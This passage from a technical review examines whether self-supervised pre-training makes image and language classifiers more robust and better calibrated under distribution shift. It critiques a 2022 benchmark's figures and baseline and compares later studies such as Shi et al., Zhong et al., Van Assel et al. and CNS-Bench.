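| CIFAR-10 | 86.85 | 72.17 | 89.33 | 89.10 | 90.12 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.22 | 58.06 | 64.40 | 68.71 | 71.02 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 76.05 | 61.17 | 78.92 | 79.25 | 80.97 |

Jigsaw prediction did best on all three CIFAR test sets, raising accuracy by 3.3 points on ordinary images, 4.8 on corrupted ones and 4.9 on newly collected ones. However, it removed about a quarter of the baseline's errors on ordinary images and only about a seventh on corrupted ones. It seems to have made the classifier better overall, with little sign of any special resistance to corruption.

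Rotation prediction raised accuracy by 2.5 points on ordinary images and by 2.9 on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1, but lowered it by 1.8 on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. A benchmark needs more than one kind of shift because testing only on new photographs would have made the network look more robust.

Context prediction did badly everywhere except on ordinary MNIST digits, and it lowered the score on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by almost 15 points. But it was competitive in results that Gidaris and colleagues compiled for networks pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, with a new classifier trained on the fourth layer. Context prediction reached 45.6%, compared with 45.3% for jigsaw prediction and 50.0% for rotation prediction. Its poor results in the 2022 benchmark therefore probably come from the set-up. An 11-pixel patch contains very little of an object, and the network receives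 only two patches in context prediction, compared with all nine in jigsaw prediction.

Every task lowered accuracy on MNIST-C, by 5.3 to 8.4 points. The table lacks the standard deviations promised for accuracy, but losses this large over ten runs are unlikely to be chance. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci point to the lack of background in images of digits. They did not test other possible explanations. LeNet5 passes only 84 numbers to its output layer, compared with 640 in the Wide ResNet, so a second task may leave too little capacity for the first. Rotation prediction is also poorly suited to digits, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and a 0 looks much the same either way up.

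MNIST-C has another problem as a test of these tasks. Four of its 15 corruptions are rotation, scaling, shear and shift, the same four operations used in geometric-transformation prediction, so the shared layers of that network had already processed such images in training, while the baseline had not. The network still lost 5.3 points, but this earlier exposure may explain why it lost the least.

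### Confidence

| Score | Baseline | Context | Rotation | Geometric | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| NLL, MNIST-C | 1.54 | 2.11 | 1.92 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| NLL, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 3.04 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| NLL, CIFAR-10-C | 3.42 | 5.14 | 2.62 | 2.80 | 2.52 |
| NLL, CIFAR-10.1 | 2.00 | 4.51 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| ECE, MNIST | 0.0107 | 0.0099 | 0.0119 | 0.0105 | 0.0114 |
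| ECE, MNIST-C | 0.1759 | 0.2091 | 0.2085 | 0.1792 | 0.2042 |
| ECE, CIFAR-10 | 0.1115 | 0.2414 | 0.0820 | 0.0908 | 0.0851 |
| ECE, CIFAR-10-C | 0.2858 | 0.3663 | 0.2725 | 0.2580 | 0.2407 |
| ECE, CIFAR-10.1 | 0.1993 | 0.3372 | 0.1584 | 0.1706 | 0.1628 |

Rotation, geometric-transformation and jigsaw prediction had lower NLL and ECE than the baseline on all three CIFAR test sets. Jigsaw prediction scored best on corrupted images and rotation prediction on the other two sets.

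All of these networks estimate their uncertainty badly in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10-C, all five had an NLL above 2.30, the score a network would get by giving every class a probability of 0.1, even though they were right on 58% to 71% of the images. They must have given extremely low probabilities to many true labels.

Bui and Maifeld-Carucci suggest that the better scores may be only a side effect of better accuracy, and their figures allow a rough check. If a network is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On CIFAR-10-C that gives about 94.8% for the baseline (66.2 + 28.6) and 95.1% for jigsaw prediction (71.0 + 24.1). On this estimate, the jigsaw network was about as confident as the baseline but right more often. The sum for rotation prediction is about 91.7%, so that network was less confident on corrupted images. It is the only one of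 the four that had a lower ECE than the baseline without being more accurate.

They also examined the entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

which is 0 when the network gives one class all the probability and 2.30 when it gives all ten classes the same. The jigsaw network's entropy was often close to 0, both on brightened CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-10.1. The paper calls this under-confidence, but it is the opposite: an entropy of 0 means complete confidence.

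Bui and Maifeld-Carucci also say that a reliable model should have high entropy on all shifted images. This is too strict. High confidence is appropriate when a network correctly recognises a horse in a brightened photograph, and a network that became unsure of every brightened image would be badly calibrated. The ECE figures are better evidence that these networks were overconfident.

### Where the text and the table disagree

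The paper's text gives the baseline an ECE of 0.0851 and an NLL of 0.7136 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the table gives 0.1115 and 0.9988. The ECE in the text is jigsaw prediction's, and the NLL looks like jigsaw prediction's 0.7316 with two digits swapped. The table is probably right, because the improvements the text claims (about 0.3 in NLL and 0.02 in ECE) are roughly consistent with the table's baseline figures.

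The paper's text overstates the accuracy gains shown in its table. According to the text, three of the tasks gained around 4 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and self-supervised models gained more than 5 on CIFAR-10-C and more than 4 on CIFAR-10.1. In the table, the gains on ordinary images are between 2.3 and 3.3 points, no task gained 5 points on CIFAR-10-C, and only jigsaw prediction gained more than 4 on CIFAR-10.1. The text also states that almost all the self-supervised models improved accuracy, without mentioning that rotation prediction lowered it on CIFAR-10-C.

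Bui and Maifeld-Carucci call jigsaw prediction the most stable and reliable of the four image tasks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 supports that description. On MNIST-C, however, geometric-transformation prediction beat it on all three scores, although the paper counts jigsaw prediction among the least harmed methods.

### A weak baseline

The supervised baseline, a Wide ResNet 28-10, reached only 86.85% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues got 94.7% from a smaller Wide ResNet. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) reports 95.9% accuracy, an NLL of 0.160 and an ECE of 0.024 for the same architecture as the baseline. That network used Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, but dropout is unlikely to explain much of the nine-point gap.

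A more likely cause is the training recipe. In their 2019 study, Hendrycks and colleagues randomly cropped and mirrored the training images and used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting. Nado and colleagues apply the same augmentation to CIFAR images in the library on which this benchmark is modelled. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci list neither augmentation nor weight decay among their settings. They also trained on only four fifths of the images, which probably mattered less.

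The lack of ordinary augmentation in the baseline weakens the main result considerably. Transformed images give the shared layers more variety, as cropping and mirroring do, so part of the gain from self-supervision may disappear once the baseline has ordinary augmentation. The plain supervised network of 2019 averaged 72.3% accuracy over the same 19 corruptions, while the best self-supervised network of 2022 averaged 71.0%.

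Researchers still report the same metrics on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and much better values are possible. *TrustMix* (2026), which presents a method for pre-trained models under distribution shift, reports an ECE for VGG16, an older network, of 0.010 on ordinary images and 0.164 at the highest corruption strength. The best average over all five strengths in the 2022 benchmark was 0.241.

### Why the two rotation results differ

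Bui and Maifeld-Carucci do not discuss the conflict with the 2019 result. They write that the earlier study tested generalisation only on unshifted data. This is wrong because Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C.

| | 2019 study | 2022 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet 40-2 | Wide ResNet 28-10 |
| Angles | 4 | 8 |
| Weight of the rotation loss | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Augmentation | cropping and mirroring | none listed |
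| Ordinary images, without and with rotation | 94.7% → 95.5% | 86.85% → 89.33% |
| CIFAR-10-C, without and with rotation | 72.3% → 76.9% | 66.22% → 64.40% |

Neither paper isolates the cause, so these explanations are inferences. The most interesting candidate is the number of angles. Gidaris and colleagues compared several versions of the task on CIFAR-10 and found that features from four angles gave 89.06% accuracy, against 88.51% from eight. They suggest that turns of 45 degrees are harder to tell apart and leave visible traces. Unlike a quarter turn, a 45-degree turn requires computing new pixel values and leaves the corners of the picture empty. Gidaris and colleagues cropped the corners away, but Bui and Maifeld-Carucci do not mention doing so.

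If the corners or the resampling revealed half of the angles, the network could have solved part of the task by detecting fine traces in the pixels, which noise and blur destroy. That would fit the results, in which rotation prediction helped on ordinary and newly collected photographs and hurt only on corrupted ones. This possibility is also a reason to prefer four angles, which *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) recommends and another robustness study, *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), used. Still, the difference that Gidaris and colleagues measured was only half a point, on uncorrupted images.

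The lower weight is a less convincing explanation, because it should shrink the effect of rotation prediction but is unlikely to reverse it. The number of rotated copies may matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues had the network predict all four rotations of every image in a batch, which Gidaris and colleagues had found significantly better than picking one rotation at random. The formula in the 2022 paper has only one transformed copy per image.

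Augmentation probably explains the difference on ordinary images. The 2019 baseline was already trained on augmented images and gained only 0.8 points from rotation prediction. The 2022 baseline apparently was not, and it gained 2.5 points. Retraining the 2022 network with four rotation angles, cropping and mirroring would take little work and settle most of the question.

### BERT and GPT-2

For text, Bui and Maifeld-Carucci started from two language models that others had pre-trained. BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap, and GPT-2 learned to predict the next word from the words before it. The researchers added a linear classifier to each model and fine-tuned it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, saying that somebody is a lacto-vegetarian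 neither implies nor rules out that she loves cheese.

This part of the benchmark has no supervised baseline (a network of the same design without pre-training), so it can show which of two pre-trained models did better, but not whether self-supervised learning helps.

The sentence pairs come from MultiNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced this dataset. For each sentence they were given, crowd workers wrote one that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false, so the three labels are about equally common.

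| | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 82.4% | 53.3% |
| Accuracy, shifted data | 81.0% | 48.7% |
| NLL, original data | 0.531 | 0.921 |
| NLL, shifted data | 0.514 | 1.090 |
| ECE, original data | 0.155 | 0.046 |
| ECE, shifted data | 0.166 | 0.031 |

The paper describes GPT-2 as much better calibrated than BERT, which is true by ECE. But when three labels are equally common, a model that always assigns each a probability of one third has an ECE of almost 0 and an NLL of 1.099. GPT-2's NLL on shifted data was 1.090, so its probabilities were hardly more informative than an even three-way split. Its ECE even improved under the shift while its accuracy fell. BERT's confidence was further from its accuracy, but its NLL on the shifted data was less than half of GPT-2's. A developer can also correct much of BERT's miscalibration after training without changing any of its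 answers, whereas there is no similarly simple way to raise GPT-2's accuracy.

GPT-2 scored only 53.3%, which probably means something went wrong in fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues reached 64.8% with a simple network that adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence and ignores their order, and always choosing the most common label scored 36.5%. GPT-2's score is closer to that 36.5% than to BERT's score, so it is not a fair test of next-word prediction as a form of pre-training. The cause of the low score is hard to trace because Bui and Maifeld-Carucci give no training settings for the language models and no spread over repeated runs.

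They also seem to have misdescribed the shift. According to their paper, the models trained on written language and faced transcribed speech in the test. MultiNLI is not divided like that. It has ten genres, and according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) only five of them have training data. The "matched" test set uses those five genres and the "mismatched" set the other five:

- The training genres are fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, travel guides and telephone conversations. Telephone speech is the largest of them, with 83,348 of the 392,702 training pairs.
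- The mismatched genres are the report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, fundraising letters, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, essays on language and face-to-face conversations. Only the last of these is speech.

Speech therefore makes up about a fifth of the material on both sides. Unless Bui and Maifeld-Carucci split the data their own way, which they don't mention, they tested a very mild change of genre and source. The best network of Williams and colleagues scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched pairs, but fell to 60.7% on SNLI, an older collection built from short photo captions. BERT's loss of 1.4 points on the mismatched pairs shows that it copes with new genres of fairly similar English, but not that it is robust to distribution shift in general.

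### What affects calibration in fine-tuned language models

A much larger study from the same year used the harder shift. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and on a different one for the same task:

- for natural language inference, from MultiNLI to SNLI;
- for judging whether a review is positive, from film reviews to restaurant reviews;
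- for choosing the most sensible continuation of a sentence, from SWAG to HellaSWAG, a version built to mislead models.

They compared BERT with four later models (XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), repeated each run with six seeds, and released 120 combinations of model and method.

All five models were less well calibrated on the shifted data. ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to it, in every setting, and also made the fewest mistakes. In its pre-training, unlike BERT's, a second model replaces some words and ELECTRA learns to spot the replacements. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this helps because the model never has to learn from text with artificial gaps. BERT had the highest ECE on the original data. It also had the least pre-training text, 16 gigabytes against 85 to 161 for the others, so the amount of text may matter as much as the pre-training task. The study did not separate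 the two effects, because pre-training new models was too expensive.

Xiao and colleagues found that the larger version of a model was usually slightly worse calibrated on the original data but better calibrated on the shifted data. Under shift, the more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated. In the 2022 benchmark, GPT-2 was less accurate than BERT but had a lower ECE, which is another reason to distrust GPT-2's result, although Xiao and colleagues did not test GPT-2.

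The cheapest remedy worked best. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs $z$ by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

With raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.94 at $T = 1$ and 0.74 at $T = 2$. It still ranks first, so accuracy does not change. Although Xiao and colleagues fitted $T$ on held-out data from the original dataset, temperature scaling lowered ECE more than Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble of five models did, and the improvement was larger on the shifted data.

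Ovadia and colleagues found instead that temperature scaling lost much of its advantage under strong shift and that ensembles held up best. Ensembles work when their members make different mistakes, but the members here, unlike networks trained from scratch, all started from the same pre-trained weights, which Xiao and colleagues suggest left them too similar. The evidence on temperature scaling is less conclusive, because the study used one shifted dataset per task and did not vary the strength of the shift.

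The loss used in fine-tuning also matters. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with five losses and recommend focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes surer of the right answer:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true label, and $\gamma$ was 5 for $p$ below 0.2 and 3 otherwise. The factor is 0.34 at $p = 0.3$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.9$, so training does little to raise $p$ once it is high. Label smoothing also discourages complete confidence, by moving a tenth of the target probability away from the true label. Both methods gave lower ECE than the ordinary loss.

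More recent work often studies language models that generate text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares many ways of scoring these models' confidence, including prompting for a probability and averaging the model's uncertainty over the words it produces. These scores depend on the prompt and the generated text as well as the model, so the results may not apply to a classifier built on BERT.

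## Self-supervised against supervised pre-training: controlled comparisons that disagree

Hendrycks et al. and Bui and Maifeld-Carucci used auxiliary training for their image classifiers. Developers more often start from a pre-trained network and must choose between one trained with labels and one trained without them. Several groups have compared the two, mostly using the same network design and training images for both. They measured accuracy but did not report calibration.

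Controlled comparisons disagree about whether self-supervised or supervised pre-training produces more robust models. In *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) found that features learned without labels were more robust to distribution shift than features learned with them. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that a self-supervised network lost accuracy much faster than a supervised one on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, Zhong and colleagues (2022) got both results, depending on whether they corrupted the images before or after pre-training. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which images the researchers altered and how they trained the final classifier.

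### A misleading clue in the training images

If every training photograph of a car has the digit 0 beside it and every photograph of a plane has the digit 1, a supervised network can get every label right by reading the digit, so its training doesn't require it to learn what cars look like. Self-supervised training rewards a network for capturing the whole picture, so Shi and colleagues expected it to learn both the digit and the vehicle.

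They tested this on such images, from the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, and on CdSprites, in which the colour of a shape reveals whether it is a square, an oval or a heart. The shifted test images pair digits with vehicles, or colours with shapes, at random, so the clue is useless. The comparison also includes two realistic datasets. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and the network has to detect whether a patch shows breast cancer. FMoW contains satellite images from five continents, and the network has to classify the type of infrastructure.

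Shi and colleagues compared a supervised network with two families of methods that need no labels. Joint-embedding methods (here SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) train a network to give similar embeddings to distorted copies of the same image. Autoencoders compress an image and restore it. The supervised network was trained with the same image distortions as the others, so differences in distortion cannot explain any advantage of the self-supervised methods.

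They then evaluated each network with two linear probes, one trained on the original training data and the other retrained on a small set of shifted images. In each table cell, the first figure is the original probe's accuracy on shifted test images, and the second is the retrained probe's accuracy. The paper reports the second figure and the gain from retraining, so the first figure here is the second minus the gain.

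| Accuracy on shifted images (%) | Joint embedding | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles beside digits | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.6 → 79.9 | 50.7 → 51.5 |
| Coloured shapes | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.4 → 52.5 | 33.3 → 44.0 |
| Tissue | 81.0 → 89.8 | 55.2 → 86.9 | 79.4 → 86.8 |
| Satellite images, worst group | 22.3 → 29.6 | 15.5 → 22.8 | 28.7 → 35.6 |

With the original classifier, every method performed at chance on the two artificial datasets (50% for two vehicles and 33.3% for three shapes). The joint-embedding networks had learned about the vehicles, but the classifier on top relied on the digit instead. Their advantage therefore helps only developers who can supply some labelled images without the misleading clue. Robinson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about contrastive learning in 2021, but Shi and colleagues point out that this earlier work did not separate the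 features from the classifier.

The effect also requires colour to predict shape perfectly. When colour predicted shape with a correlation of 0.75 instead of 1, retrained classifiers recognised the shapes perfectly on both the supervised and the joint-embedding networks.

### Tissue and satellite images

Results on the realistic datasets were less clear. On tissue images, the joint-embedding networks led by three points with the retrained classifier and by less than two with the original one. Accuracy varied by one or two points between runs, and SimSiam, at 86.7%, did no better than the supervised network. On satellite images, the supervised network was about six points ahead with either classifier.

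Shi and colleagues nevertheless count the satellite result partly in favour of self-supervision, because of a measure they call shift sensitivity:

$$s = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}$$

The familiar accuracy uses the original classifier and the shifted accuracy uses the retrained one. On satellite images, $s$ was 37.7 points for the supervised network, which fell from 73.3% to 35.6%, and 9.1 points for the joint-embedding networks, which fell from 38.7% to 29.6%. The joint-embedding networks had less room to fall because they started with much lower accuracy. Low sensitivity does make it easier to predict how a network will perform after a shift, as Shi and colleagues argue, but the supervised network was still more accurate after this one.

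Short training may have held the self-supervised networks back. All the networks were trained for at most 10 passes through the tissue images and 60 through the satellite images. On CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues trained most joint-embedding methods for 200 passes to roughly match the accuracy of a supervised network trained for 30.

Shi and colleagues also made versions of both datasets with an adjustable shift, removing training images to strengthen the correlation between the label and the hospital or continent. At a correlation of 1, one hospital might supply only cancerous tissue and another only healthy tissue. The joint-embedding lead on tissue grew from 3.0 points on the original data to 4.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 7.5 at 1. On satellite images, the supervised lead shrank from 6.0 points to 2.3 at a correlation of 0.5, and at 1 the supervised network was 1.2 points behind.

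This supports the idea that labels do the most harm when they come with a misleading clue. However, in the tissue results at a correlation of 1, BYOL scored 74.8% and the supervised network 73.4%, a small gap given that the supervised network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points across runs. Removing images also made the training sets smaller, so the correlation may not explain the whole decline.

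### Corruption after pre-training

Zhong and colleagues used image changes that are not part of ordinary augmentation. Gamma distortion changes each colour value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 255, to

$$\left\lfloor 255\left(\frac{x}{255}\right)^{\gamma}\right\rfloor$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$ the image becomes much brighter, and a value of 64 turns into 193. With $\gamma = 5$ every value up to 84 turns into 0, so detail in the darker areas disappears.

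Patch shuffling destroys spatial structure. Global shuffling cuts the image into square patches and rearranges them, keeping the detail within each patch. Local shuffling leaves the patches in place and scrambles the pixels inside them. Every image in a dataset gets the same rearrangement. The shuffled images can be unrecognisable to people, since the purpose was more to find out what information each method depends on than to imitate real conditions.

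Accuracy losses here are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. Zhong and colleagues studied corruption after pre-training using eleven downloaded ResNet-50 networks that had learned from clean ImageNet photographs, two with labels and nine without. They tested the networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier on five smaller datasets. The supervised networks lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy on average, while the joint-embedding networks lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. With one exception, the joint-embedding networks also lost a smaller share of their accuracy after full fine-tuning.

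The size of this advantage depended on the dataset. On photographs of car models, the average relative drop was 52.2% for the supervised networks and 41.3% for the self-supervised ones. On CIFAR-10, the drops were 31.8% and 28.5% respectively. The relative drop on the car photographs is an unreliable measure because the supervised networks recognised fewer than 30% of the clean images.

Among vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the joint-embedding networks also lost less of their accuracy under corruption, but the size of their advantage depended on which supervised network they were compared with. On CIFAR-10, one supervised transformer lost 32.3% of its accuracy and another, DeiT, lost 25.0%, while DINO, a joint-embedding network, lost 20.9%. The gap between the two supervised networks was therefore larger than the gap between DeiT and DINO. MAE had the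 smallest relative drop, 20.0%, but it started from 77.1% accuracy, compared with DeiT's 95.4%, and DeiT remained more accurate than MAE under five of the six corruptions.

### Corruption before pre-training

When Zhong and colleagues corrupted the pre-training images instead, the supervised network did better. On CIFAR-10 its average drop was 16.7%, compared with 20.3% for MoCo v2, a contrastive method that compares each image with a store of earlier ones. MoCo v2 did best of four joint-embedding methods, while DINO dropped 25.2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet the gap was far larger, with drops of 6.65% for the supervised network and 28.0% for MoCo v2.

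In these tests the evaluation images had the same corruption as the training images. The ranking was the same when the evaluation images were clean, with average drops on CIFAR-10 of about 33% for the supervised network and 38% for MoCo v2.

Random cropping seems to cause much of the problem with shuffling. Joint-embedding methods learn by matching crops, and a crop from a shuffled image no longer has the same overall structure as the image. To check this, Zhong and colleagues cropped images before shuffling them, so that every crop had a consistent structure. MoCo's average drop over four kinds of shuffling then fell from about 23% to 6%, slightly below the 8% drop of a supervised network trained with the same order. The weakness therefore seems to come more from how augmentation and corruption interact than from learning without labels.

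Changing the make-up of the training set had the opposite effect. Zhong and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 training photographs with computer-generated versions and tested on real ones. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 80.0%, while MoCo v2's fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%.

They also trained on an uneven subset of ImageNet, with up to 1,280 images in some classes and as few as 5 in others, and on a balanced subset of the same size. The relative drop in accuracy from balanced to uneven data was 3.2% for the supervised network and 0.7% for MoCo v2. MoCo does not use labels in pre-training, which may be why it is less sensitive to the number of images in each class. But the supervised network was still more accurate on the uneven data, at 44.9% compared with 32.1% for MoCo v2.

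Zhong and colleagues also looked for the reason that joint-embedding networks coped better with corruption after pre-training. They suspect that supervised training squeezes the embeddings of each class too close together. To measure how widely embeddings spread, they used

$$U = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2}\right]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two random images and $f$ gives embeddings of length 1. $U$ is larger when the embeddings are further apart. Adding a small reward for spread to supervised training on CIFAR-10 left accuracy on clean images at 94.2% and raised it on globally shuffled images from 39.7% to 44.3%. This was a small experiment with one network design, but it suggests that developers can get some of the benefit without giving up labels.

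### Why labels help with noisy training images

Van Assel and colleagues compared SimCLR with a supervised network on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture and augmentations. They applied ImageNet-C corruptions to the training set, and each image kept the same corruption throughout training. As fog and frost corruptions grew stronger, the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to about 40%.

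The training images were therefore corrupted. The test images probably were too, because Van Assel and colleagues say so for a related experiment on the same data, though not for the comparison with supervised learning. The result agrees with what Zhong and colleagues found when they corrupted images before pre-training, and it does not contradict their finding that joint-embedding networks are more robust when the pre-training images are clean.

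Van Assel and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified linear model. Each image is a sum of separate components, of which $k$ carry useful information and the rest are noise. Let $v$ be the variance of a component across the images and $a$ the variance that augmentation adds to it. With enough images, a joint-embedding network keeps the $k$ components with the highest values of

$$\frac{v}{v+a}$$

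The network keeps whatever stays most similar between two distorted copies of an image. A useful component with $v = 4$ and $a = 1$ scores 0.8, while a noise component with $v = 9$ and $a = 1$ scores 0.9, so the network keeps the noise over the useful component. Fog that appears in both copies, for example, helps the network recognise them as the same picture.

More images would not change these scores. A supervised network, however, is trained on many horse images with different noise but the same label, so with enough examples it learns to ignore the noise.

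A joint-embedding network can learn to ignore the noise if the augmentations contain noise of the same kind. If augmentation adds fresh noise with the same variance as the original, the noise component's score falls to $9/(9+1+9)$, or 0.47, and the network drops it. In experiments, adding mild fog to the augmentations raised SimCLR's accuracy on images with strong fog from 49.0% to 67.1%. Adding matching noise helped SimCLR in 67.5% of the 80 combinations of corruption type and strength. However, the developer has to know what kind of noise to add, and the theory assumes that noise and useful information are separate, which is often untrue of photographs.

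The theory also predicts that strong noise hurts reconstruction methods more than joint-embedding methods, because reconstruction must restore whatever varies most in the image. With weak noise, reconstruction should depend less on its augmentations. On ImageNet photographs with three kinds of corruption, MAE lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy between the mildest and the strongest level, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. These figures may overstate MAE's weakness because they come from linear probes, which put it at a disadvantage even on clean images.

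### Generated images with a gradually growing shift

*Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (Chhipa et al., 2023) found that self-supervised features get markedly worse as shifts and corruptions grow stronger. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) lets researchers vary the strength of more realistic changes, such as snowfall or a painted style.

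They started from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and trained small sets of extra weights that push its output towards a particular change. If $\theta$ are the model's original weights and $\theta_{\text{shift}}$ the extra ones, the generator uses

$$\theta + s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}$$

and a larger $s$ gives heavier snow or a more painted look. The extra weights only act in the last 75% of the generation steps, so the layout of the picture stays much the same. The benchmark has 192,168 images of 100 ImageNet classes, with eight changes of style and six of weather, smoke or dust.

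A filter removes images that no longer show the right object, and a user study found that about 1% of the remaining images were still wrong. The filter relies partly on DINOv2, a successor to DINO, so it could favour images that similar networks recognise easily.

Dünkel and colleagues compared training methods on the same architecture, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The self-supervised networks they used had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels and then been fine-tuned with labels. In the table, the total error is the mean corruption error, scaled so that AlexNet scores 1. The added error is its relative version, which counts only the mistakes that appear as the shift grows.

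| Training of ViT-B/16 | Added error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, standard | 0.926 | 0.569 |
| Supervised, DeiT | 0.746 | 0.437 |
| Supervised, DeiT3 | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| Supervised, with the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.722 | 0.460 |
| DINO | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| MAE | 0.732 | 0.386 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.669 | 0.379 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pre-training improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. This holds for DINO and MoCo v3, but MAE, measured by added error, did slightly worse than the supervised network trained on more data.

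The choice of supervised baseline matters more. The conclusion rests on the standard supervised ViT, which has by far the worst scores in the table. DeiT3, a later recipe for training the same design using only ImageNet photographs and their labels, has the lowest added error of all and comes just behind MoCo v3 and MAE in total error. Average accuracy over all strengths of shift was 81% for the standard supervised ViT, 87% for DeiT3 and DINO, and 88% for MAE and MoCo v3. Self-supervision therefore has a large advantage over the older supervised recipe but almost none over DeiT3.

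DINO's result is uncertain. The paper gives its added error as 0.636 in one place and 0.676 in another. It also lists DINO's accuracy as 84% at both of the two strongest levels of shift, while every other network's accuracy falls between them, so there may be an error in the data. A version of DINO that seems to have only a linear probe on top scored 0.851, so changing the classifier made a bigger difference than changing from DINO to MAE.

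### Which disagreements remain

The table sorts the results by what was different about the pre-training images and by which images the final classifier learned from.

| Test | Pre-training images | Classifier learned from | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and coloured shapes | misleading clue | shifted images | joint embedding |
| Vehicles and coloured shapes | misleading clue | original images | nobody, all at chance |
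| Tissue | unaltered | shifted images | joint embedding, narrowly |
| Satellite images | unaltered | shifted images | supervised |
| Gamma and shuffling after pre-training | unaltered | corrupted images, probably | joint embedding |
| Gamma and shuffling before pre-training | corrupted | corrupted images | supervised |
| CIFAR-10 with fog, frost and others | corrupted | corrupted images, probably | supervised |
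| Generated style and weather | unaltered | original images | about equal, against DeiT3 |

The clearest disagreement between these comparisons disappears when pre-training on corrupted images is considered separately from pre-training on clean ones. Joint-embedding methods learn from the images alone, so corruption that their augmentations don't match harms them more than it harms supervised networks. Labels that correlate with a misleading feature, or imbalanced classes, do more harm to supervised networks. A developer with noisy scans but reliable labels therefore has reason to use the labels, or at least to adapt the augmentations to the noise.

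"More robust features" can mean different things depending on which labelled examples the classifier is given. Shi and colleagues gave it examples from the shifted data, and Zhong and colleagues apparently did the same in their nearest-neighbour tests. Their results show which features are easier to adapt to a shift that has already happened. For a developer who cannot collect labelled examples after a shift, the results with the original classifier are more relevant. With that classifier, the joint-embedding networks led by less than two points on tissue, trailed by six on satellite images, and were about level with DeiT3 on generated images.

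The amount of pre-training data explains much less of the disagreement. Nearly all the comparisons used the same images for both sides, except for the network that Dünkel and colleagues tested with ImageNet-21k. The supervised wins under corruption did come from datasets smaller than ImageNet. But dataset size cannot be the whole reason, because on CIFAR-10 the supervised network did better with shuffling and MoCo v2 did better with generated training images.

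Sorting the results this way does not explain why supervised training did better on satellite images but worse on tissue, since both tests used the same network design and the same kind of retrained classifier. The joint-embedding networks were already far behind on familiar satellite images, so they may have needed longer training. Repeating the satellite test with networks of equal accuracy on familiar images would show whether the labels made the difference.

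## What developers report for large self-supervised image models

A team that downloads a large pre-trained network can rarely repeat controlled comparisons like those of Shi and colleagues, so it has to rely on the developers' published figures. MAE (2021), DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025) each reported accuracy on largely the same shifted versions of ImageNet. But the image size, classifier and pre-training data all changed from one release to the next, so comparing the three tables of results gives a misleading picture of progress.

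Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, combined DINO's self-distillation with a second task, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden image patches. Their largest network has 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the approach up to 6.7 billion parameters.

### Accuracy on the shifted test sets

The table gives results for the largest network of each release. The last column is an error, so lower is better there.

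| Model | Classifier | Image size | ImageNet | -A | -R | -Sketch | -C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | fine-tuned | 224 | 86.9 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
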